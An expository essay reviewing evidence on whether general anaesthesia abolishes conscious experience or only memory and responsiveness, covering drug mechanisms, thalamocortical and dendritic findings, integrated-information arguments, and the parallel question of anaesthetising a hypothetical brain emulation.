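# Whether general anaesthesia abolishes experience or only the memory of it, and what would do the same for an emulated brain

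## What general anaesthesia does, and why its effect on experience is in doubt

General anaesthesia is a reversible state that doctors induce with drugs so that a patient can have surgery. Brown, Pavone and Naranjo (2018), in *Multimodal General Anesthesia*, define it by unconsciousness, amnesia, immobility and a reduced response to injury, while the body's basic functions remain stable. An anaesthetist can see that a patient is immobile and can ask about memory afterwards, but has to infer unconsciousness. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008), in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, write that the drugs undoubtedly make people unresponsive and amnesic, but that it is harder to establish how far they make people unconscious. Consciousness here means experience: there is something it is like to be in the state, whether or not the person remembers it, reports it or is aware of their surroundings. The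 question also matters for brain emulation, the still hypothetical copying of a particular brain into software, because anyone who wanted to anaesthetise such a copy would need to know what the drugs do to the original.

Consider a woman having her gallbladder out. The anaesthetist injects propofol and she soon stops answering. Another drug paralyses her muscles, a tube goes into her windpipe and a machine takes over her breathing. She lies still for an hour. In the recovery room she says that the last thing she remembers is the needle, and nothing more comes back to her that week. Several inner histories fit these facts:

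- She experienced nothing between the injection and waking up.
- She experienced nothing for most of the hour, but surfaced for a minute when the tube went in, heard a voice, and lost the memory of it.
- She dreamed, and the dream faded before anyone asked.
- She was dimly aware of voices and pressure, without pain or distress and without any wish to move.
- She felt the surgeon cut, could not move, and formed no memory of it.

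*General anaesthesia as fragmentation of selfhood*, by Sleigh, Warnaby and Tracey, includes most of these in a table of possible mental states, along with rarer ones such as a sense of floating outside the body. They suspect that partial consciousness during anaesthesia is quite common, but concede that nobody knows the rate, because the drugs block memory so strongly.

### The aims of an anaesthetic and the drugs that serve them

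Oliver Wendell Holmes coined the word "anaesthesia", meaning a lack of sensation, in 1846 to describe the state of a patient who had breathed ether and undergone surgery without apparent suffering. For decades afterwards, patients were usually given a single drug. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* (Garcia, Kolesky and Jenkins, 2010) calls this practice dangerous because the effective dose was not far below the dose that caused serious harm. Anaesthetists now combine smaller amounts of several drugs, each given mainly for one effect, in an approach called balanced anaesthesia.

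Propofol, injected into a vein, usually starts the unconsciousness. A continuing infusion of propofol, or an inhaled vapour such as sevoflurane, then maintains it. Opioids provide most of the pain relief by damping injury signals in the spinal cord and brainstem. Muscle relaxants produce immobility by acting where nerves meet muscles. They do not affect consciousness, so a person given only a relaxant would be awake but unable to move or breathe. Midazolam, a sedative in the same family as Valium, calms patients beforehand and also weakens the formation of new memories. Dexmedetomidine both sedates patients and dulls their response to injury, and at light doses they remain easy to rouse.

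Ketamine fits this scheme less neatly. Chauhan and Khan (2026), in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, give rough intravenous doses: about 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram relieves pain, 0.5 to 1 produces detachment from one's body and surroundings, and 1 to 2 makes a patient unresponsive enough for general anaesthesia. They warn that these ranges overlap and vary from person to person. Of the ten general anaesthetics that Garcia and colleagues list, seven mainly strengthen the brain's chief inhibitory receptor, while ketamine, nitrous oxide and xenon mainly block an excitatory one. A conclusion about propofol's effect on experience may therefore not hold for ketamine.

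Christof Koch writes in *Safely Switching Consciousness Off and On Again* (Scientific American) that anaesthetists can remove pain, memory, movement and awareness independently. This is true of movement but only partly true of pain, memory and awareness. None of the listed drugs removes awareness while leaving memory and responsiveness intact, which is a large part of why the effects are so hard to tell apart.

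Amnesia is one of the aims of general anaesthesia. Although midazolam, which impairs memory, is often given, Brown and colleagues say that anaesthetists manage amnesia implicitly, by making the patient unconscious. A patient who experiences nothing has nothing to remember. But the drugs that make the patient unconscious also act on memory directly, so a patient who remembers nothing may have experienced nothing, or may have had experiences and forgotten them.

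Pain relief raises a similar difficulty. Brown and colleagues distinguish nociception, the passage of signals about harmful stimuli through the nervous system, from pain, the conscious perception of those signals. Their example of nociception is a patient, unconscious on propofol alone, whose heart rate and blood pressure rise at the incision. Their example of pain is a patient with an inadequate local anaesthetic who says "Ouch". That patient's heart rate and blood pressure would rise too, so the monitor would show much the same thing in both cases. The propofol case is nociception without pain only if propofol has removed consciousness, which is the point at issue.

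### Experience, connectedness, responsiveness and recall

Much of the confusion comes from using one word, "awareness" or "unconscious", for several things. Sanders, Tononi, Laureys and Sleigh distinguished them in *Unresponsiveness ≠ Unconsciousness* (2012), and coma researchers have since adopted their distinctions. Luppi, Cain and colleagues restate them in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (2021) as follows. Consciousness is subjective experience, whatever the experience is about. Connectedness is experience of the environment, which for a surgical patient includes what the surgeon is doing to the body. Responsiveness is behaviour in answer to a stimulus or command, excluding reflexes such as an arm jerking away from a needle.

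Explicit recall, the ability to say afterwards what happened, has to be added as a fourth item because it is what hospitals ask about. Mashour (2022), in *Consciousness*, notes that anaesthetists usually use "awareness" to mean unwanted awareness during surgery that the patient later remembers. The reported rate depends heavily on this definition. The study page of the University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* gives a rate of 0.1–0.2% of patients for awareness with recall, compared with 4.6% who responded to a command in an earlier study that kept one hand free of the paralysing drug.

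The four items combine in the ways below. Connectedness is a kind of experience, so nobody can be connected without being conscious.

| Experience | Connected | Responsive | Recalled later | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A patient talking to the anaesthetist before the first injection |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A patient who squeezes a hand on command during anaesthesia and afterwards remembers nothing |
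| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Accidental awareness: a paralysed patient who can later describe the operation |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | A paralysed patient who feels the operation and forgets it |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | A dream, or a ketamine hallucination, that the patient reports on waking |
| Yes | No | No | No | A dream that fades before anyone asks |
| No | No | No | No | The state that most patients expect from surgical anaesthesia |

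The woman with the gallbladder was unresponsive and recalled nothing. She may have felt the operation and forgotten it, dreamed and forgotten the dream, or experienced nothing. Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019), in *General Anesthesia*, expect plain unconsciousness, the third possibility, to be the most common state under anaesthesia. That seems a sensible starting guess, but it remains a guess in her case because her stillness and lack of memory fit all three possibilities equally well.

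Even without a muscle relaxant, a patient who doesn't respond may still be conscious. Some anaesthetics, at doses near the threshold of unconsciousness, block working memory, the short-term store that holds an instruction while a person carries it out. Alkire and colleagues infer that a patient may fail to respond because they forget the command immediately. Sleigh and colleagues add that a patient might hear and understand the request but have no impulse to act. Complex activity may also go with little or no experience, and Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*, mention sleepwalking as an example. Even the hand-squeezing row of the table therefore relies on the assumption that a patient who responds is having an experience.

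Nilsen and colleagues argue that people's reports are good evidence when they describe an experience but much weaker evidence when they deny one, because nobody can observe their own absence of experience, and someone who forgot an experience would also report none. They accept that consciousness can be absent, and give brain death, with a flat electroencephalogram (EEG, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), as an example everyone can agree on. Large enough doses of some anaesthetics also flatten the EEG of a living patient, so Alkire and colleagues conclude that experience must vanish somewhere between the point where a patient stops responding and the point where the EEG goes flat. It is uncertain where in that range experience vanishes, and whether ordinary surgical doses reach that point.

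### Sedation, surgical anaesthesia and the measurement of dose

Sedation and surgical anaesthesia are parts of a single dose range. A lightly sedated patient is calm and drowsy and answers when spoken to. At higher doses, the patient responds purposefully only to a shake of the shoulder or a painful pinch, and under surgical anaesthesia even the scalpel should not rouse them. Propofol is used across the whole range, from colonoscopy to open-heart surgery.

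The difference matters for interpreting experiments, because volunteers in a laboratory often get less drug than surgical patients do. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* states that the unresponsiveness it studied corresponds to moderate sedation and is not comparable with surgical anaesthesia. Surgical patients are not necessarily further from experience than the volunteers, however, because surgery stimulates them while the drugs sedate them. According to Bonhomme and colleagues, a patient's state depends on the balance between the drugs, their concentration and the intensity of the stimulation, so a dose that is ample before the incision may be too little after it. They cite a study in which about 5% of patients showed connected consciousness immediately after a breathing tube was inserted, which is itself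 a strong stimulus.

Anaesthetists usually state doses of inhaled drugs as multiples of the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC. This is the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. For sevoflurane in a middle-aged adult, it is roughly 2% of the gas in the lungs, so 0.5 MAC is about 1%. The unit allows comparison between vapours of very different strength, and it gave laboratory researchers a range of realistic concentrations to work with.

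MAC is a seriously flawed guide to experience because it measures movement, and Garcia and colleagues report that the sites which determine it lie in the spinal cord. A vapour could therefore stop a patient from flinching by acting on the spinal cord, whatever its effect on the cortex. Propofol and other intravenous drugs have no MAC in the ordinary sense, so anaesthetists use a computed estimate of the drug's concentration at the site where it acts. *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation* states that no direct clinical sign reliably shows how deep the anaesthesia is, particularly its hypnotic and amnesic parts.

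The effects also occur at different doses. *Capturing Pain in the Cortex during General Anesthesia* notes that both inhaled and intravenous anaesthetics can block memory at doses considerably lower than those that remove consciousness or movement. So there is a range of doses in which a person experiences things and remembers none of them. Hardly anyone disputes that this range exists, but there is disagreement about how often patients are in it during surgery.

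### Three views of what the drugs do

One view is that anaesthetics end experience, so patients have nothing to remember. Another is that the drugs block memory and movement while experience, possibly including pain, continues. A third is that experience continues in some form but the drugs cut it off from the world and the body, much as sleep does during a dream.

These possibilities are not mutually exclusive. Ketamine might disconnect a patient whom propofol would have made unconscious, and one patient might pass through all three conditions in a single operation. For the patient, dreaming during surgery is fairly harmless if the surgery doesn't affect the dream, but feeling the operation and then forgetting it is more serious. Some researchers now describe the goal of anaesthesia as preventing connected experience, whether or not other experience continues. When researchers asked people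 which states they would accept during an anaesthetic, the answers varied, and Bonhomme and colleagues report that the prospects of remembering and of feeling pain mattered most.

### The same question for an emulated brain

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Making one would require mapping the brain's neurons and their connections, writing equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and running the whole system on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human being. The equations would contain parameters, which are adjustable numbers that set properties such as how strongly one neuron excites another, how long an inhibitory current lasts, and how readily a connection strengthens with use. A parameter-level anaesthetic would be a reversible change to those numbers that stops experience while the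 emulation keeps running.

One obvious way to anaesthetise an emulation is to copy a drug. Propofol and sevoflurane prolong inhibitory currents, so the operator could prolong the same currents in the model. If the emulation stopped responding, and remembered nothing once the original settings were restored, the operator would know about as much as an anaesthetist whose patient wakes with no memory of the operation. The new settings may have ended experience, left the emulation dreaming, or only prevented it from acting and storing memories. The operator could easily do the last of these on purpose by stopping the connections from changing with use and disconnecting the output to the simulated muscles. The emulation would then look anaesthetised from outside while whatever experience it had continued.

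It is also uncertain whether an emulation has any experience to begin with, a doubt that doesn't arise with surgical patients. Mashour observes that medicine has long worried about mistaking unresponsiveness for unconsciousness, and that sophisticated machines raise the opposite worry, of mistaking responsiveness for consciousness. Either mistake is possible with an emulation, since it might talk fluently without feeling anything or feel a great deal while silent. Pausing the program would rule out hidden feeling, because nothing that could feel would be running. But pausing doesn't help someone who needs the simulated brain to stay active, for instance to test a repair to it.

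## The view that anaesthesia abolishes experience

Researchers who hold that anaesthetics end experience argue from what the drugs do to the brain, not from the patient's stillness or lack of memory. People stop responding at about the dose at which distant parts of the cortex stop exchanging information, and experience plausibly depends on that exchange. Alkire and colleagues published the best-known version of this argument in 2008. George Mashour at the University of Michigan, and Emery Brown and Patrick Purdon at Massachusetts General Hospital, have since gathered much of the evidence, though they locate the breakdown in different places.

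### From the receptor to the network

A neuron fires when excitation pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, counters excitation by opening channels called GABA-A receptors, which let chloride ions into the cell and hold the voltage below the threshold. Propofol binds to the same receptors and keeps the channels open longer each time GABA arrives. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes the effect on relay neurons in the mouse thalamus, which passes most sensory signals to the cortex. Propofol made their inhibitory currents longer and larger. It also made their membranes leakier, so the effects of excitatory inputs faded before they could add up and make the neuron fire, as they normally would.

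Sevoflurane and isoflurane, another inhaled vapour, strengthen the same receptors. But Kordas reports that imaging of the visual cortex in mice breathing 1.2% isoflurane showed reduced GABA transmission and less excitation of the inhibitory neurons. A drug can therefore lengthen individual inhibitory currents and still leave some inhibitory cells less active than before.

Under anaesthesia, the steady firing of wakefulness gives way to a slow on-off pattern across the cortex. Alkire and colleagues write that at intermediate doses, neurons alternate about once a second between an "up-state", in which they are ready to fire much as in waking, and a "down-state", in which synaptic activity stops for a tenth of a second or more. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, recorded this pattern in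 macaques, with spikes largely confined to the up-states. Neurons do something similar in deep sleep.

Anaesthetics also change signalling between the thalamus and cortex. Kordas describes neurons in the rat thalamus that normally keep firing for as long as a whisker is stimulated. Under high concentrations of isoflurane, they fired only briefly at the start of stimulation. Blocking GABA-A receptors locally restored the longer response in most of these neurons, which links the change in signalling to the receptor. On the human EEG, propofol adds slow waves of less than one cycle per second and shifts the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 cycles per second) from the back of the head to the front.

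The slow waves disrupt communication because they aren't synchronised across the brain. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Windows to Consciousness*, summarise recordings that Laura Lewis, Brown, Purdon and others made from inside the human cortex as propofol took effect. Neurons fired only during a particular phase of the local slow wave, and the waves in distant regions were out of phase, so one region was often silent while another was active. *Sevoflurane Induces Coherent Slow-Delta Oscillations in Rats* points out that the waves were still synchronised over a few millimetres. Activity within local circuits stayed coordinated while activity across the cortex became fragmented, and patients stopped responding soon after the slow rhythm appeared.

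### The thalamus as a switch

Brain imaging made the thalamus an early candidate for where anaesthetics act to cause unconsciousness. According to Alkire and colleagues, a drop in its metabolism and blood flow is the most consistent regional change at or near loss of consciousness. Some researchers proposed that the thalamus works as a switch for consciousness, which the drugs turn off by making thalamic neurons too inhibited to carry signals to and from the cortex. Experiments on the intralaminar nuclei, small groups of thalamic cells with widespread connections to the cortex, seemed to work this switch in both directions. Injecting a drug that mimicked GABA put rats to sleep, while a tiny injection of nicotine woke rats that were breathing an anaesthetic concentration of sevoflurane.

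Electrical stimulation can also rouse anaesthetised monkeys. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, review experiments in which Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues passed current into the central thalamus of macaques under anaesthesia. The animals opened their eyes and moved, and their apparent level of consciousness tracked activity in the central thalamus and the deep layers of the cortex. Bastos and colleagues reversed propofol's effects in macaques by stimulating the thalamus while the drug was still present.

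These are the best causal experiments in the field, because the researchers changed the brain and observed the resulting change in state. But the recovery was only partial, and Suzuki and Aru conclude that stimulating the thalamus isn't enough to restore full consciousness. A monkey also can't report whether it was experiencing anything before the stimulation, so it may have gone from no experience to some, or from dreaming to being aware of the laboratory.

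Other findings suggest that the thalamus follows the cortex. In volunteers given a light dose of sevoflurane, relative thalamic metabolism fell by 23% while they were still awake and answering. In patients with brain electrodes already implanted, the cortical signal changed the moment they lost consciousness, but the thalamic signal barely changed for another ten minutes. In animals, removing the cortex abolishes the usual effects of anaesthetics on the thalamus. Alkire and colleagues therefore suggest that low thalamic activity may reflect cortical activity, although they also think that cortical regions may need the thalamus to communicate efficiently.

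Brown, Purdon and their colleagues made a more specific case for the thalamus using dexmedetomidine, the sedative from which patients rouse easily. *Disruption of thalamic functional connectivity is a neural correlate of dexmedetomidine-induced unconsciousness* (Akeju, Loggia and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements of glucose use in ten volunteers and blood flow in seventeen. Activity fell in the thalamus and in frontal and parietal cortex. Yet activity in the cortical regions still fluctuated together as it had in waking, and the clearest loss was in the link between the thalamus and a group of cortical regions that are active at rest. When the volunteers recovered, that link returned although blood flow stayed low. The team concludes that losing thalamocortical connectivity is sufficient for unconsciousness. However, the team counted volunteers as unconscious when they didn't open their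 eyes on request, so strictly the result concerns unresponsiveness.

Sleep and arousal centres lower in the brain influence the thalamus, and some researchers think that anaesthetics work by taking over these centres. Isoflurane directly activates sleep-promoting neurons in one such centre, the ventrolateral preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. If anaesthesia depended on that nucleus, destroying it should make animals hard to anaesthetise. Mashour (2014), in *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness*, reports that the animals resist at first but become unusually sensitive to the drugs after prolonged insomnia.

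### Lost feedback within the cortex

Mashour argues that anaesthetics disrupt communication within the cortex itself. On this account, they largely spare the sensory signals that travel forward from the primary sensory areas to the parietal and frontal cortex, but interrupt the signals that travel back, which carry context, expectation and attention. Many theories of consciousness treat these returning signals as essential to perception.

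To test for this in patients, researchers need a measure with a direction. One that they use is transfer entropy, which is the amount by which the past of one signal improves the prediction of another. For the influence of a frontal signal F on a parietal signal P, it is

T(F→P) = H(next P | past P) − H(next P | past P and past F),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the frontal past adds nothing, T is zero. Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, applied a version of this measure, along with a second method, to the EEGs of eighteen surgical patients before, during and after anaesthesia. Frontal influence on the parietal cortex dropped with both propofol and sevoflurane. Mashour adds that a later study found the same under ketamine, while the flow from parietal to frontal cortex survived.

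Evoked responses, the brain's electrical reactions to a brief stimulus, are consistent with this. When rats see a flash, the visual cortex's early response survives anaesthesia, but the response after about a tenth of a second, which probably depends on returning signals, weakens as the dose rises. The brainstem's response to clicks hardly changes even at doses well above normal. MIT News' *The way sensory prediction changes under anesthesia* describes a similar result with sounds. Sensory regions went on processing them, but information about which sounds were unexpected no longer reached the front of the brain. This is a failure of forward transmission, so anaesthesia may not spare forward signals completely.

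The human data are also less uniform than the account requires. Ding and colleagues pooled six studies with 97 participants and found that anaesthesia reduced connectivity between the front and back of the brain, but the size of the effect varied widely between studies. They also discuss work by Ma and colleagues, who analysed recordings from the surface of a monkey's cortex and found that propofol *increased* the coupling between a frontal region and the parietal region to which it sends dense connections. Mashour answers that two regions can be tightly coupled and exchange little, as they would if both were following the same simple rhythm. That is a fair point, but it means that measuring coupling can't settle the matter without also measuring what the signals carry.

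A more serious doubt is whether experience needs the frontal cortex. Alkire and colleagues note that large frontal injuries alone don't cause unconsciousness. They also cite a comparison of propofol with thiopental, an older intravenous anaesthetic. At equivalent doses, both drugs deactivated the back of the cortex, but only propofol deactivated the front. They think the more likely target is a region towards the back, where the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet. Patients with damage there on both sides may move restlessly and show no sign of perceiving anything. If the frontal cortex mainly serves decisions and reports, a patient who lost feedback from it might stop answering while still having experiences.

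### The uncoupling of dendrites from cell bodies

Suzuki and Larkum looked inside single cells for the point where anaesthesia disrupts signalling. Large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex have their cell bodies deep in the tissue and a long apical dendrite that reaches the surface. Feedforward sensory signals arrive mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other cortical areas and the thalamus arrives at the dendrite's far tips. Input this far away would have little effect on the cell body if the dendrite carried it passively, but the dendrite contains channels that can amplify it. Several inputs together trigger local spikes through NMDA receptors. These combine to trigger a larger calcium spike further down the dendrite, which makes the cell body fire a burst.

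In 2020 they tested whether this chain survives anaesthesia. They used a tiny optical probe to light only the tips of the dendrites in mice whose layer 5 neurons responded to light. Suzuki and Aru recount that the light quickly made the cell bodies fire when the mice were awake. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, the signal faded on its way to the cell bodies, which hardly fired. Drugs that blocked metabotropic glutamate receptors or muscarinic acetylcholine receptors, which adjust a neuron's responsiveness rather than directly exciting it, uncoupled the dendrites from the cell bodies in the same way. Silencing a higher-order thalamic nucleus did too, according to *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents*.

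The finding would explain why both the thalamus and cortical feedback seem to matter. The thalamus helps keep the dendrites coupled, the feedback arrives through them, and the cells send their output back to the thalamus and on to other parts of the cortex. Suzuki, Aru and colleagues have built a theory of consciousness on this arrangement. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* that different anaesthetics made these cells, and no other cortical cell type, fire in step across the mouse cortex. The synchrony began when the animals seemed to lose consciousness and ended when they seemed to regain it.

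Uncoupling between dendrites and cell bodies may not mean that experience is absent. *Somato-dendritic decoupling of L5 pyramidal neurons across sleep-wake states* (Seignette, 2026) reports that in mice in REM sleep, the apical dendrites become less active while the cell bodies fire as much as before or more. In people, the most vivid dreams occur in REM sleep. If the human cortex behaves like the mouse's, people dream while their dendritic signals are weakened, and the uncoupling may instead mark separation from the surroundings. The ketamine result also suggests this, since ketamine often produces vivid hallucinations, although the xylazine in the mixture is itself a sedative.

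*Convergent Control of NREM Sleep and Anesthesia* (Wasilczuk, Takekawa and colleagues, 2025) complicates the idea that anaesthesia simply weakens layer 5. The researchers searched the brains of mice for neurons that had been active under isoflurane and found an unexpected cluster in layer 5 of the prefrontal cortex. When they tagged these neurons and imaged them directly, just over half were more active under isoflurane than in waking, compared with 13% of prefrontal layer 5 neurons in general and none of the neurons they imaged in the somatosensory cortex. Most of the tagged neurons belonged to a type that sends its output to the thalamus, hypothalamus and other structures below the cortex and has few connections to other cortical areas.

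The team then controlled the tagged neurons with designer drugs. Exciting them during isoflurane anaesthesia cut the animals' chance of righting themselves by more than half and strengthened the slow waves in the EEG. Inhibiting them weakened the slow waves. Exciting them without an anaesthetic produced longer and deeper non-REM sleep. So part of the cortex seems to actively help produce the anaesthetised state. This doesn't contradict Suzuki and Larkum, because a cell can fire more even when input to the tips of its dendrites doesn't affect its firing. But a model that damped every layer 5 neuron equally would misrepresent the prefrontal cortex.

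### The microtubule hypothesis

Microtubules are hollow protein rods that form part of a neuron's skeleton, give it its shape and serve as tracks for moving supplies. In a minority view, the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum processes in microtubules give rise to consciousness and that anaesthetics work by disturbing those processes. Some anaesthetics do bind to tubulin, the protein that microtubules are made of. In 2024 Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College found that rats given epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules, took about a minute longer to lose their righting reflex under isoflurane.

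That result is compatible with the hypothesis but gives little support to its quantum part. Neurons need microtubules for ordinary transport, so a drug that stabilises them could change an animal's sensitivity in many ways. If Penrose and Hameroff were right, an emulation that modelled only neurons and synapses would leave out the anaesthetic's target, and perhaps the source of experience.

### From lost integration to lost experience

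Alkire and colleagues connect the brain changes to experience through integrated information. Information here means the number of alternatives that a state rules out. A system with *n* equally likely states generates log₂ *n* bits when it enters one of them, which is 1 bit for a coin, about 2.6 for a six-sided die and about 40 for a die with a trillion sides. They argue that any experience, even of plain darkness, is highly informative because it excludes countless other experiences. Experience is also unified, in that nobody with an intact brain sees the left half of a scene independently of the right.

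Anaesthetics could undermine this in two ways. The cortex might break up into many small systems, like one huge die replaced by a heap of coins. The heap as a whole can still land in an enormous number of ways, but no single system distinguishes more than two of them. Or the cortex might stay connected and lose its variety, so that the whole of it switches together between a few patterns. Slow waves that are out of step across centimetres fit the first description, and layer 5 neurons firing in unison fit the second. The argument for lost experience then runs:

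1. At doses that make people unresponsive, anaesthetics fragment activity in the cortex and thalamus or reduce it to a few stereotyped patterns.
2. Human experience requires activity there that is both unified and varied.
3. What remains at those doses is less than experience requires.
4. Therefore people have no experience at those doses.

The evidence for fragmentation and stereotypy is good, at least for propofol and the anaesthetic vapours. Evidence from outside anaesthesia supports the claim that experience needs unity and variety. In deep sleep the cortex shows similar slow waves, and people woken from it early in the night often report nothing. In a generalised convulsive seizure much of the cortex is intensely active in unison, and the person is unconscious. The cerebellum, which consists of small, nearly independent modules, can be damaged without loss of consciousness. The claim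 also doesn't depend on one theory. Researchers who think experience arises when information becomes available throughout a "global workspace" also expect experience to be lost when distant regions stop communicating.

This support is partly circular, however. Researchers classify seizures and deep sleep as unconscious mostly because people don't respond during them or report nothing afterwards, but the reliability of those same signs is in question for surgery. The comparison with REM sleep helps, because the same sleeper who reports nothing from deep sleep can report a dream an hour later. Even so, someone woken from deep sleep may have had an experience and forgotten it.

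The weakest part of the argument is the claim that too little integration remains for experience, because nobody knows how much a minimal experience needs. Alkire and colleagues regard consciousness as graded and describe it as shrinking or dimming under sedation, so a large loss of integration might leave a smaller experience rather than none. They suggest that the final collapse may be abrupt, which would make the unknown threshold less of a problem, but an abrupt loss of responses isn't direct evidence of such a collapse. Their proposed quantity, Φ, can be calculated rigorously only for small simulated systems, and approximations for the whole brain depend on the choice of formula. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* found that an early version didn't fall consistently under propofol or after severe brain injury, whereas a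 revised version did.

### Drugs that fit badly

Ketamine is the hardest case. It lodges in open NMDA receptors and blocks these excitatory channels, which amplify signals in the dendrites. Chauhan and Khan describe an influential model in which low doses mainly affect inhibitory neurons, which are constantly active. This reduces the inhibition of pyramidal neurons and makes the cortex more excitable. A large single injection produces bursts of fast gamma activity, at about 27 to 40 cycles per second, that alternate with slow waves. Ketamine also acts on the HCN1 channel, and animals without this channel are harder to make unresponsive with the drug.

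The table compares the main drugs at doses that stop people responding. It draws on Akeju and colleagues, Mashour, Ding and colleagues, and Chauhan and Khan.

| Drug | Activity of the thalamus | Communication between frontal and parietal cortex | EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, sevoflurane | Falls | Frontal feedback drops | Slow waves and a frontal alpha rhythm |
| Dexmedetomidine | Falls | Largely intact | Resembles the second stage of non-REM sleep |
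| Ketamine | Rises | Frontal feedback drops | Fast activity, alternating with slow waves after a large injection |

People can become unresponsive on ketamine without a fall in thalamic activity. On dexmedetomidine they also seem to do so without a general breakdown of links within the cortex, although the scans behind that entry measured whether regions fluctuated together, not which influenced which. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness*, Mashour and Hudetz (2017) respond that dexmedetomidine mainly lowers the *level* of consciousness through the arousal centres, ketamine mainly disorganises its *contents* in the cortex, and propofol and the vapours do both. This would explain why neither dexmedetomidine nor ketamine works very well as the only drug for an operation. On this account, though, unresponsive people can be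 in quite different states.

Mashour's best candidate for a mechanism common to propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine is the loss of frontal feedback. But Kordas describes volunteers who were unresponsive on ketamine and afterwards reported vivid experiences. If ketamine removes the feedback and experience continues, losing the feedback can't be what ends experience. It might still explain why these people ignore the room around them. This is consistent with Mashour's wording, since he calls unresponsiveness an imperfect stand-in for unconsciousness and describes the link with feedback as only a correlation.

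The integrated-information account explains ketamine better. The cortex of an unresponsive person on ketamine still reacts to a magnetic pulse in a complex way, almost as it does when awake. In the same comparison, people on propofol or xenon had simpler responses and reported no experience. Xenon, like ketamine, mainly blocks NMDA receptors, so the drug's effect on the pattern of brain activity predicted the reports better than the receptor did. A defender can therefore accept that ketamine is an exception to the rule that anaesthetics end experience and still hold that experience needs integration. However, the reports were given after waking, and propofol impairs memory, so some people may have had experiences they couldn't report.

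The same problem affects any search for a common mechanism that starts from behaviour. Researchers give subjects different drugs until they stop responding, then look for a change they all share. That change may explain the lost responses, the disconnection from the surroundings or the lost experience. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, for instance, links low thalamic activity to disconnection rather than to lost experience, because many of its unresponsive volunteers reported experiences after waking.

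Hudson (2020), in *Anesthesia as Decoupling?*, extends the worry beyond mammals. Anaesthetics stop worms moving, slow the movements of plants and make amoebae unresponsive, so the loss of human consciousness may be a by-product of something the drugs do to cells in general. Hudson discusses an experiment by Mehraj Awal and colleagues, who recorded about 120 neurons in the heads of roundworms. At a moderate dose of isoflurane or sevoflurane, the worms stopped responding and their neurons lost their normal coordination, but the neurons' average activity barely changed. Activity fell throughout the network only at about twice that dose. A worm may have no experience to lose, so loss of coordination is evidence of lost experience only in a brain where coordination supports experience.

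Mashour replies that worm studies measure only movement, and that the ability of worms to move without a motor cortex doesn't show that it plays no part in human movement. The reply is sound, and anaesthetics could have a general effect on neurons and still abolish human experience. But the argument still depends on the claim that integration supports experience in people, which worm studies can't test.

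### Burst suppression and the flat EEG

The case that anaesthesia abolishes experience gets stronger as the dose rises. In the slow-wave range, the cortex still spends part of each second in up-states that resemble waking, and local circuits still process sounds and sights. At higher doses, the up-states shorten into bursts and the silences between them grow. The EEG then shows burst suppression, in which it is nearly flat for seconds at a time between brief surges across the whole cortex. Alkire and colleagues point out that such a cortex is hyperexcitable, since a flash, a sound or a touch can set off a surge. But the surge is much the same whatever caused it. A system with only two states, on and off, generates at most 1 bit of information, far less than a waking brain with its vast repertoire of states.

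Treating burst suppression as two states is a simplification. Kordas cites recordings from the surface of the human cortex in which networks of slow electrical activity persisted through deep burst suppression, as did some of the normal relationship between slow and fast rhythms. It is therefore hard to rule out a brief or very simple experience during a surge, but a sustained experience, such as following a conversation or feeling an operation from one moment to the next, is much harder to reconcile with a cortex that keeps falling silent for seconds at a time.

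When the EEG is continuously flat, almost any view on which experience depends on signalling between cortical neurons implies that experience has stopped, unless some activity is too weak or too deep for scalp electrodes to detect. The argument then hardly needs a theory of integration. But anaesthetists rarely anaesthetise patients that deeply, and in routine surgery they usually try to avoid even burst suppression. The woman having her gallbladder out would normally spend most of the hour with slow waves and alpha rhythms, and there the argument depends on how much integration an experience needs.

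## The view that anaesthesia blocks memory and movement but not experience

The woman having her gallbladder out lay still because a relaxant had paralysed her muscles, and propofol impairs memory formation. If a cortex full of slow waves is still integrated enough for experience, she might have felt the whole operation, and those two effects could explain everything the anaesthetist saw and everything she said in the recovery room. There is some precedent for this. In the 1940s some doctors operated on patients who had received a paralysing drug and no general anaesthetic, and others have given amnesic drugs to patients who they feared were awake.

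### Dennett's curare and amnesic

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the worry its best-known form in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978; also in his collection *Brainstorms*, 1981). The essay asks whether a robot could be in pain, and examines how drugs stop pain in people. Dennett imagines an amnesic drug that leaves experience and memory intact for some hours, then erases all memory of those hours. He combines it with curare, which paralyses the muscles but leaves the mind clear. A patient who had surgery on this mixture would feel every cut, know that she was feeling it, and be unable to tell anyone. Afterwards she would have no complaint, because as far as she could tell, she had received an ordinary anaesthetic.

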